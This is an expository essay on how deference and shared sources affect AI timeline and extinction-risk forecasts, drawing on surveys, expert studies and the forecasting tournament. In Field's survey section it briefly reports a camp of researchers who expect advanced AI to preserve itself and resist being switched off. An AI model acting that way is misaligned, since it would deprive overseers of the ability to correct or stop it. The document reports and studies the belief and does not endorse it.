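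Clarke wanted people to say whom they were deferring to and how. Someone might say that she put her own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and got 2030, or that she had no view of her own and didn't know whom to trust. A listener learns much more from either answer than from "2030" alone.

One reader replied with a story from 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI was about to pass a certain milestone. Asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted thought so. The reader questioned a couple of people further and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI passed the milestone about a year later. Those who repeated the claim had picked a good source, but they added little or nothing to what Hassabis had said.

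### Whom people said they followed

At Kokotajlo's suggestion, Clarke tried to measure this. That month, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. They could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression. Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, published the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023).

Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, well ahead of everyone below them. Giving more points for a first choice than for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

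Clarke and McCaffary thought that some of these people's views rested on the same assumptions or arguments, so they also counted by cluster. They put Cotra, Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra's model in one cluster, Open Philanthropy. They grouped Yudkowsky with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, and put Kokotajlo in a cluster of his own. The five people whom respondents named most often, apart from themselves, therefore fell into three clusters.

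This fits Clarke's suspicion but doesn't give a number. Anyone could take the survey, and respondents ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one. They also had to decide for themselves how much checking makes a borrowed view their own. Readers suspected that many had been too quick to call a view their own, because people in this community admire those who have an inside view. One suggested that the results showed whom people *claim* to defer to. Another pointed out that some of the less popular sources probably deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky too, which would mean more deference than the survey measured.

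Even a sincere respondent could be wrong about this. A commenter on Clarke's first post described hearing someone give technical reasons for a date. The listener thinks she is judging the reasons, but she may be using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. She also hears only the reasons the speaker chose to give.

A community can cite many forecasters and still rely on only a few opinions. Suppose its members give one forecaster 30% of the weight on average, four others 10% each, and thirty more 1% each. If all 35 are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the community's combined forecast is only as reliable as a simple average of seven or eight of them. If the most popular forecasters share a model, it is even less reliable.

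The survey took place just before ChatGPT was released. Many people have joined the debate since then, and the survey can't show whom they rely on.

### Three voices and one dataset

People can also share evidence without deferring to each other. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), the AI Futures Project (a small forecasting group) and the company Anthropic each said that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. Their agreement sounds like strong confirmation because they have different interests.

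But the institute's figure was for METR's time horizon at 80% reliability. The AI Futures Project also starts from METR's time horizons, and Anthropic's figure appears to describe the same series. Each group added some judgement in choosing which systems to include and where to start the trend, but none of the three figures came from a separate set of tests. If METR's tasks suit AI systems better than real work does, as Naam argues, all three are wrong for the same reason.

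Forecasters' own judgement can matter, though. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), forecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. Doubling every four months would take it past six hours, but the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. So these forecasters had not simply adopted the four-month figure, even though their question was about METR's data.

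Some evidence about the speed of progress is separate from METR's and would still count if METR's tasks turned out to be flawed. The UK institute runs its own tests of how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic has compared its systems with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic's researchers also estimated that the system made them about four times as productive, though the paper describes this as probably too high. These results support the claim that AI is improving quickly, but they don't give a doubling time, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

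### Asking thousands of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, for which the group contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues and received 2,778 replies. The group ran the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes them in detail.

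| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 5% | 10% |
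| Mean probability of the same | 16% | 18% |

AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) has a good answer to the common objection that only worried researchers would bother to reply. The group wrote to each researcher individually, described the subject as "the future of AI progress", and offered payment. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else.

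This last result is good evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the 5%, but it also makes the 5% less informative. Someone who can't remember thinking about a question has probably reported something close to her starting point, and a thousand starting points contain no more evidence than one. Respondents who had thought about the question a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The arguments may have persuaded them slightly, or people who already found the risk large may have spent more time thinking about it.

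The researchers answered separately but may not have formed their opinions separately. The first AI Impacts survey was one of the most discussed papers of 2017, and the invitations to later surveys linked to earlier results. AI Impacts points out that those links did not emphasise extinction. Still, some people who answered 10% in 2024 may have been remembering a figure they had seen in the news, and the results don't show how many.

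Experts in a *Delphi* study depend on each other more directly, because they see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round study with 272 experts. The experts judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, by 2030. Learning from each other may have improved their answers, but the final figures don't combine 272 independent judgements.

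A large sample also doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. In the 2024 survey, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. With that many people, sampling error would rarely exceed two or three percentage points, but the wording of a question can matter far more. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably take over every occupation, yet the researchers' predicted dates for these two milestones differed by 56 years.

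Wording may also affect the risk figures. AI Impacts mentions one experiment in which people first read examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. The group knows of no other study that found this effect and doubts that it explains a median of 5%, since someone who means one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1%.

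AI systems' answers are a more extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to much the same question. Their median was 10%, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' estimates had ranged from 0% to 100%. Companies train these models on much of the same text, so the models' agreement probably adds very little to what people had already written. Answers from three chatbots should therefore not be counted as three more independent opinions.

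### What the researchers knew

People who have never met the main arguments about AI risk can't have weighed them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether respondents had met these arguments. He surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked on AI safety, mostly from a single fellowship programme.

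Field asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power and survival help with almost any goal, which Carlsmith's argument relies on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (21% knew it well or fairly well, which Field's abstract misreports as the share who had heard of it.) A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

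Their opinions were also less settled than a single percentage suggests. Although 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Field suspects that sceptics are often unconvinced because they don't know the research. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It may also partly reflect the fact that people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field had each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule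 out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of his explanation, but it was the only part of the study where he controlled what people knew.

The researchers least likely to have borrowed their opinion about AI risk from people who work on AI safety are also the least likely to know those people's arguments. A listener who wants independent opinions should value theirs for being independent of that group, but discount them for being less informed about its arguments. These researchers may also have borrowed their opinion from others, since a person can pick up a dismissive view from colleagues as easily as a worried one.

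Field's respondents fell roughly into two camps. One camp tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals, that people could always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. The other expected advanced systems to try to preserve themselves. DeMarzo and colleagues' model predicts that beliefs will line up this way in groups whose members keep averaging their opinions. But the first camp's beliefs also support one another logically, since a tool without goals would not resist being switched off. Either way, someone who holds all three has not reached three separate conclusions.

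Opinions may also divide by workplace. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more, because they see new systems first, or they may have persuaded each other. The first explanation is a reason to give their opinions more weight and the second a reason to give them less, but interviews can't easily separate the two.

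### Who gets heard

Even when people form their opinions independently, the opinions we hear can be misleading if people with certain views are more likely to speak. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The wording differed slightly and two years had passed, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

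Selection also affects which experts appear in the news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%.

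Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, then published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda put it at no less than 10%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, reports that Palisade acknowledged finding people through its own contacts and over-representing safety teams. Coxon's resignation may have prompted others to state opinions they already held. But a reader who heard four worried experts within weeks learned little about how many of their colleagues disagree.

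A calculation shows how much selection can weaken evidence. Suppose a thousand people each study the arguments for AI risk alone. If the arguments are sound, 300 of them become worried, and if they are unsound, 100 do. Half of the worried people then take jobs working on AI risk, as do 2% of the unworried. The field ends up with 150 worried members and 14 unworried ones if the arguments are sound, and with 50 worried and 18 unworried if they are unsound.

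If a person picked from the whole thousand is worried, that is evidence that the arguments are sound, with a likelihood ratio of 3. But 91% of the field is worried if the arguments are sound and 74% if they are not, so a worried person from the field gives a ratio of only about 1.2. An unworried person from the field is much stronger evidence, but against their soundness, with a ratio of about 1/3, because such people should be rare in the field if the arguments are sound. Nobody in the example copied anybody, so a listener who corrected only for copying would still be misled.

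Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who thought AI was likely to end in disaster might never have become AI researchers. AI Impacts' surveys probably also include too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds respondents.

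### Missing arguments and unwelcome critics

People also select which arguments to publish. Some people who expect a catastrophe say that the most convincing argument for it would explain how easily someone could build a dangerous system, and that responsible people therefore keep it private. If so, the published case for worry is weaker than the full one. But a listener can't check this, and someone with no good argument could make the same claim. If she raises her estimate of the risk because of arguments she hasn't seen, she is deferring to the people who claim to have them. Companies also keep evidence private, as Anthropic did with the data behind METR's November report, and the missing evidence might be reassuring or alarming.

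Communities also choose which outsiders to ignore. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* used the term "anti-deference" for rejecting people because they contradict the community's usual view, and gave the psychologists Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus as examples. If Marcus says that present methods can't produce human-level AI, and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people in the field may respond by expecting it sooner. The commenter thought the same habit led people to ignore subjects that might bear on timelines, such as cognitive science and the history of technology.

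People are rarely justified in moving away from a critic's opinion because he holds it. His opinion is evidence against a claim only if he is more likely to hold it when the claim is false than when it is true, and few people are that reliably wrong. Reacting against the same person also makes a group's opinions less independent. If a hundred people each shorten their timelines because the same critic annoyed them, they have all made the same mistake, although none of them would list him as a source. The same is true of sceptics who move away from Yudkowsky's views because he annoys them.

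### How many opinions there are

No survey so far can replace Clarke's "ten" with a reliable number, and the right number depends on the question. The three groups that gave a four-month doubling time relied mainly on one set of measurements. Thousands of researchers have given separate estimates of the chance of extinction, but many had barely considered the subject.

The surveys make it unlikely that everyone is repeating the same few people. Most of the academics Field surveyed barely knew the terms that Yudkowsky and Carlsmith use, so they probably did not take their opinions directly from either writer. It would also be wrong to count each respondent as a separate piece of evidence, because a change in a question's wording can move the typical answer by decades. The effective number of independent opinions is somewhere between a few and the number of respondents.

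Asking people where they got their opinions would help show how independent those opinions are. Clarke asked whom people followed but not what they believed, so his results can't show whether those who named Cotra agreed with one another on dates. A larger survey could ask each person for a date, their sources, and the date they would have given without those sources. If people with different sources gave similar dates, and said they would have given them anyway, shared sources would be a less likely explanation for their agreement.

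## Which view to report and which to act on

Asking people what date they would have given without their sources means asking for their independent impressions. Aird wanted people to volunteer these in ordinary conversation, and his 2021 post proposed three norms. People should keep track of their independent impressions separately from their all-things-considered views, feel comfortable reporting an impression even when they know that people with more expertise disagree, and make clear which of the two they are reporting. But Aird thinks they should use their all-things-considered views to make decisions.

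In an example from his own work, his impression was that humanity might be more likely to end up in a dystopia it can never escape than to go extinct, and that people should give dystopias more attention. Few others who had thought hard about such risks seemed to agree, so his considered view was closer to what most of them believed, and he used that view to choose his research and career. He still sometimes reported his impression because he feared his community would otherwise become too certain and too uniform.

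### Why a modest person should report her own view

Lewis, who thinks people should give their own opinion no more weight than a peer's, reached much the same conclusion about reporting. He called it ironic that the view a person holds before adjusting for others' opinions is usually more helpful to publish, while the modest view, which includes that adjustment, is mostly for private use.

He showed why by adding Charlie to the story of the oak. Adam's own view is 0.8, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 0.4, so the three should settle on 0.53. But Beatrice has already averaged her view with Adam's and announces 0.6. Charlie hears 0.8 and 0.6, averages them with his own 0.4, and gets 0.6. Adam's own view gets half the weight in Charlie's estimate, while Beatrice's gets only a sixth.

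The distortion can be much larger when more people speak. Suppose a hundred forecasters announce dates for human-level AI one after another. Their own estimates are typically off by ten years, with independent errors. After the first speaker, each announces a date that gives 80% weight to the average of the earlier announcements and 20% to her own estimate. The average of all hundred announcements is then typically off by 4.4 years, because the first speaker's estimate has 43% of the weight in it. If everyone had announced only their own estimate, the average would typically have been off by one year.

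Each speaker has a reason to defer, since the final speaker's announcement is typically off by four years instead of ten. But she would have done better by hearing 99 independent estimates and privately averaging them with her own. Someone who knew how much each speaker had deferred could work backwards to the original estimates, as Ann could with Ben's odds, but speakers seldom disclose how much they deferred.

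### Speaking without deferring

Larsen goes further than Aird. In his 2026 post against deferring to superforecasters, he wrote that people should generally speak from their own view, without deference, even if this makes what they say less accurate on average. He thinks listeners learn much more from it. He wants people to defer less because, when everyone keeps updating on everyone else, they have fewer new ideas and fall into cascades and groupthink. They also end up with vaguer, less well-justified versions of a belief than the person who first held it, because much gets lost when one person explains an idea to another.

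Only Larsen's worry about cascades is mainly about reporting, and a person who labels her two views can avoid cascades while still deferring in private. Larsen's other reasons concern how people spend their time. Someone who always adopts a better forecaster's number has little need to build her own model. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* called this deferring "destructively". The person may become slightly more accurate, but she no longer knows which facts should change her estimate. For example, Kokotajlo could say in advance how a year of AI companies' revenue would change his dates, but someone who had only copied his median would have to wait for him to publish a new one.

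A reader of Larsen's post doubted that having people speak from their own views would prevent groupthink, because the people around us influence which counterarguments we look for and which evidence we notice. He preferred that people say which kind of reasoning they are using. He also made a suggestion similar to Aird's proposal, that people argue from their own views but consider other people's opinions when deciding what to do.

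Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers whose opinions on coding uplift Kokotajlo took into account, follows a version of this practice. In a 2026 comment on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay about timelines, he gave perhaps a 25% chance that AI systems will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He added in a footnote that, to avoid cascades, he usually states probabilities "somewhat closer" to the view he would hold without deferring to others. Deferring makes his distribution a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but it also raises his probability for very early dates.

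His caution makes sense because other forecasters rely on him. Cotra has written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers like him at METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. She thinks they understand the important arguments as deeply as she does and have much more hands-on experience with the latest systems. Respondents to Clarke's 2022 survey named Cotra more often than anyone else as the person they followed. If Greenblatt deferred to her and published the result, she would be relying on a forecast that partly reflected her own view.

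When someone shades a number, listeners can't tell how far the speaker has moved it. This hardly matters for Greenblatt, who thinks his two views differ little. But if a forecaster's impression is 40%, her considered view is 15%, and she announces 30%, listeners can't use the 30% either as a measure of her evidence or as the probability she would bet on.

### Second opinions

A speaker can honestly report an impression even though it states a probability that she doesn't, on reflection, believe. Philosophers use an example from medicine to explain why. A patient who asks for a second opinion may want the doctor to set aside the first diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. She can do so honestly even if, knowing the first diagnosis, she believes something else. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén (2020) calls what the doctor reports *expert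 acceptance*, meaning what a person treats as true when speaking as an expert. Jurors similarly ignore hearsay in reaching a verdict, even if it affects what they privately believe.

Dellsén grants that experts who judge for themselves are individually no more accurate than experts who trust equally good colleagues. He argues that the benefit goes to the people who rely on experts' agreement. If H is a claim, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is true when every expert in a group accepts it:

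P(H | all accept) = P(H) × P(all accept | H) / P(all accept)

Dellsén compares two groups of the same size, one of which contains experts who follow one another. He assumes that each expert in one group is as likely to accept a hypothesis H as a counterpart in the other, and that both groups are equally likely to accept H unanimously if H is true. Experts who follow one another agree more often overall, which makes the denominator in Bayes' theorem larger. The probability of H given their agreement is therefore lower, so their agreement is weaker evidence for H.

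In *Value of Independence Between Experts*, Wright accepts the algebra but objects to the assumption about true claims. Experts who follow one another agree more often in general. By fixing how often they agree on true claims, Dellsén assumes that all their extra agreement is on false ones. Someone could just as well fix how often they agree on false claims, which would reverse the result.

Suppose half the claims that two experts consider are true, and each expert accepts 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones.

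| How the experts reach their answers | Both accept a true claim | Both accept a false claim | Chance that a claim both accept is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judges separately | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| They influence each other, and all the extra agreement is on false claims (Dellsén's assumption) | 64% | 16% | 80% |
| They influence each other, and all the extra agreement is on true claims (the reverse) | 76% | 4% | 95% |
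| One copies the other half the time | 72% | 12% | 86% |

The last row shows ordinary copying, which adds equally to agreement on true and false claims. The experts' agreement is then weaker evidence than if they had judged separately, so Dellsén's conclusion holds even though his assumption about true claims doesn't. He also proved his result under the weaker condition that copying raises overall agreement by a larger factor than it raises agreement on true claims. This case meets that condition, with factors of 1.24 and 1.13. Wright answers that the condition still assumes something about how the group reasons, so the proof can't show that dependence is bad in general.

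Discussion can produce the kind of influence shown in the third row. If one expert explains an argument that the other can check, both may reject a mistaken alternative that neither could have ruled out alone. This supports Aird's decision to let other people's reasons count towards an independent impression.

Wright argues that experts should judge for themselves because deferring to each other makes the group more likely to accept false claims. If Iris accepts a claim only because Jill does, nobody uses what Iris knows to look for mistakes in it. This matters only if Iris knows things that Jill doesn't. Ten identical experts who judge separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Three economists from the same central bank would probably miss more errors in an unemployment forecast than a group made up of one central bank economist, one experimental economist and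 one sociologist.

Independence also has drawbacks. Dellsén accepts that experts who judge for themselves may agree on fewer things, or take longer to agree. In a later paper, Dellsén limits the benefit of independence to questions on which others might consult the thinker. An AI researcher who answers surveys should therefore try to form her own view, but someone nobody will ask has much less reason to. Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, says that thinking for oneself is almost never the best available way to get the right answer, though he argues that it can benefit the thinker whether or not the answer is right.

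### When an impression misleads

Which number a forecaster should report depends on whether the listener will act on it alone or combine it with others. Suppose an official will fund an emergency plan only if the chance of human-level AI by 2030 is above 20%. She asks one forecaster, whose impression is 40% and whose considered view is 15%. If he answers 40% and she mistakes it for his considered view, she will fund a plan that he wouldn't fund himself. He should report 15%, unless she intends to ask twenty forecasters and combine their answers, in which case she needs the 40%.

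Officials can also misread a single date. Ord thinks that almost everyone would take a median of four years to mean somewhere between three and five, even if the forecaster's range spans decades. When a reader asked for something to tell his friends, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI transforming the world before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This wording is less detailed but makes the uncertainty clear.

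To follow Aird's norms, people must also be able to tell their two views apart. Greenblatt finds it hard to separate his because he formed them while talking to many people. Someone who learned to think about AI at one organisation may have taken her model, her starting probabilities and her sense of what needs explaining from the same few colleagues. If she tries to remove their influence, she may have no view left to report.

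People also draw the line between impressions and all-things-considered beliefs in different places. One reader of Lewis's essay suggested separating three things: the output of a person's model, what she believes after allowing for the model's faults, and what she believes after also considering her peers' views. When Lifland moved his date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, he was mostly allowing for faults in his model. He called the result his all-things-considered forecast, but most of the change belongs in an independent impression in Aird's sense, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. A listener who took the late-2030 date as Lifland's impression would overestimate his confidence in his model.

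Accepting an argument from someone you trust can be *disguised deference*. Clarke maintained that a person who adopts an argument they find persuasive isn't deferring, but trust in the speaker may be part of why they find it persuasive. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, hears an argument from a researcher she admires, and moves to 30%. If she would have moved only to 18% had a stranger made the same argument, the argument itself had a likelihood ratio of about 2, and her trust in the researcher added another factor of about 2. Her independent impression should be 18%.

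She can't easily know how much the same argument would have persuaded her if it had come from a stranger, but researchers could measure the effect of the author's reputation across a group. They could show everyone the same argument, attribute it to a well-known forecaster for half of them and to an unknown writer for the rest, and compare how much each half changed their views. Some people do notice this effect in themselves. A commenter on Clarke's post had read Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and thought his case for dangerous AI made sense, but recalled mostly deferring to him because he seemed so much smarter.

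Forecasters can share blind spots even when they form their impressions without deferring to anyone. If every forecaster in an office has read the same papers and none has studied how firms adopt new technology, they may all leave out the same delays. Asking them for independent impressions would stop them from copying one another's predicted dates, but an outsider who had studied adoption would be more likely to find the mistake.

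Most people also lack the time to form an impression worth reporting. Clarke assumed this when he asked people to name their sources. A person who invents a number after five minutes adds noise, and listeners may give that number as much weight as one that took a year's work. She would help more by saying she has no view of her own.

### One forecast in several forms

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that AI will do most human jobs by 2035. Her own evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises her probability to 40%. She then learns that most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expect this to happen much later, and she settles on 25%. She could report this in several ways.

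| What she says | What a listener can do with it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "25%." | Very little, except compare it with other numbers | Whether it is her own view, and whom she followed |
| "My own impression is 40%." | Combine it with other people's impressions | What she would bet on |
| "All things considered, 25%." | Act on it, if there is no time to ask anyone else | How much of it comes from her own evidence |
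| "25%, mostly because of the AI Impacts surveys." | Avoid counting the surveys again, or go and read them | What her own evidence suggested |
| "40% on my own evidence, and 25% after allowing for what others think." | Combine the 40% with other impressions, or act on the 25% | Whose opinions moved her |
| "AI systems already do much of the programming at AI companies, but robots still can't do most manual work." | Check the reasons and add any new ones to his own model | How strongly she weighs each reason |

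Suppose a listener also started at 10% and has separate evidence that puts him at 20%. If he hears her impression and knows where she started, he can multiply his odds of 1 to 4 by her likelihood ratio of 6 to get 6 to 4, or 60%. If he hears only "25%" and mistakes it for her impression, he will infer a ratio of 3 and arrive at 43%. He will also have counted the surveys without knowing it, so if he later reads them, he is likely to count them again.

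One reader of Lewis's essay ranked stating both views best, stating only the impression second, and stating only the considered view worst. The reader worried that calls for modesty would lead people to state only the considered view, and Lewis agreed that this was a risk. Stating both views serves the most listeners, but a journalist with room for one number may print the more alarming one. The forecaster must also separate her two views, which Greenblatt finds hard even after years of practice.

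Clarke's remedy requires less information, because a person only has to say whom she deferred to. She can usually do this even if she can't say how much she deferred, and it lets a listener notice when three people followed the same source. The listener still doesn't learn what she might have added herself, so the remedy works better for people who borrowed most of their view than for people with evidence of their own.

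Reasons are most useful alongside a number, where they let a listener check whether two forecasters are relying on the same evidence. Giving reasons without a number avoids false precision and prevents people from repeating the conclusion without the argument, but it can hide disagreement. Adam and Beatrice agreed about all the features of the tree and still gave different probabilities. Forecasters who have read the same papers are often in that position, and most of what they could learn from one another is then in their numbers.

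### Deciding what to do

A person making a decision has to act on a single probability. One commenter reported that funders had turned down research into human genetic enhancement because they expected AGI to come too soon for it to matter. Suppose such a project would pay off in twenty years, but would be worthless if AGI came first. If a funder's impression is that AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by then, acting on it would mean counting only 10% of the project's value. If her considered view is 40%, acting on that would mean counting 60%. Aird advises using the considered view, because the funder wants the money to do good and that view already includes whatever she trusts in her impression.

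A commenter on Aird's post thought that people should let their impressions guide their research and careers instead, and Aird agreed with some of the reasons. One worry is that people who share a considered view will all choose the same work, as Zollman's scientists did when they abandoned the better treatment together. But people can agree about the odds and still divide up the work. Suppose each extra hour on a problem is worth less in proportion to the hours people have already spent on it. Then if a problem has probability *p* of mattering and already gets *x* hours, one more hour is worth:

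*p* / *x*

A group gets the most from its time when an extra hour is worth the same on each equally important problem, so it should divide its hours in proportion to *p*, the chance that work on a problem will turn out to be useful. If one approach to controlling AI has a 70% chance of being the right one and another has 30%, the second should get 30% of the work even though everyone expects it to fail. Ord applies this rule in a comment on research that later AI systems might make redundant, recommending half as much work as otherwise on a topic with a 50% chance of becoming redundant and a tenth as much on one with a 90% chance.

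An individual researcher can use the same formula to decide which approach to work on. If 90% of researchers already work on the approach with the 70% chance, an hour on the other one is worth almost four times as much. She can have a good reason to work on the unpopular approach without believing in it.

### Planning for a range of dates

Ord argues that people should plan for what he calls broad timelines. Well-informed people have disagreed for years about when AI will transform the world, and anyone with a narrow range of dates must think the others are very unlikely to be right. Forecasters known for early dates also have wide ranges. In a distribution Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, but his median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates beyond 2050. The distribution puts 28% of the probability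 in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability.

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range of three to 100 years away. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. He therefore wants governments to prepare much more for early arrival than they do, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or longer.

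Ord considers whether to write another book. It would take about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New research fields and organisations also take years to grow, but they can achieve far more than their founders could alone. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for when transformative AI might arrive.

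Planning for late dates also changes which projects look sensible. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, other companies may lead in AI, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people planning for that world to rely less on today's leaders and be more open to policies that nobody would accept now.

Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still focus on early dates. He expects a given amount of work to achieve more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will be greater, and it is easier to make concrete plans for a world that still resembles this one. He also thinks that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. He has most sympathy for the objection that much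 of the work should go towards making a good future better, and that such work achieves more if AI comes late. He doesn't currently accept either part, though he is very uncertain.

The formula for dividing up work shows what they disagree about. Call the chance of AI arriving within five years *p*, and suppose work aimed at that case achieves *L* times as much as work aimed at later dates. The share of effort that should go to early dates is:

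*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*)

With Ord's 20%, early dates should get 20% of the effort if the work would achieve as much whether dates are early or late (*L* = 1), and 43% if *L* is 3. With Greenblatt's 50%, the shares are 50% and 75%. (Greenblatt's 50% is for the automation of AI research, which could come before AI is transformative in Ord's sense, so the two probabilities are not strictly comparable.) Tripling *L* changes the answer about as much as replacing Ord's probability with Greenblatt's, so two people who agree about dates could still disagree about what to work on because they disagree about *L*.

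The formula gives the best division of work across everyone. What one more person should do depends on how the work is divided now, and Ord and Greenblatt's readers disagreed about that too. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk already focus heavily on early dates and may have gone too far. One reader replied that almost no research on problems other than controlling AI explains how to solve them if AI comes soon. Ord says he is unsure because it is hard to know what everyone is working on.

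## How the two styles have fared in forecasting AI

Researchers can now check the accuracy of some of the forecasts that people use for planning. Most of these checks compare superforecasters with *domain experts*, people who specialise in the subject of the question. This is only a rough test of the two styles, because superforecasters reason about causes as well as base rates, and many experts just extend trends. The groups also differ in whom they talk to and why they agreed to take part.

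Nobody can usefully score the forecasts that matter most, those of human extinction. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance and another gives it 3%. If humanity survives, the first will have given survival a 99.62% chance and the second 97%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. Researchers therefore have to score people on other questions and then ask whether those scores indicate how accurate their extinction forecasts are.

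### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those two percentages are the median answers of superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. They made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

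| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes human extinction (follow-up group) | 0.225% | 2% |
| The same, assuming AGI arrives by 2070 (follow-up group) | 1% | 6% |

The follow-up group consists of the participants who also answered a survey after the tournament. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Scott Alexander, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that this threshold is hard to reach, since people on remote islands would survive most disasters.

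According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, four months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants, who had a financial reason to persuade others. However, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the experts' dates grew by 35%.

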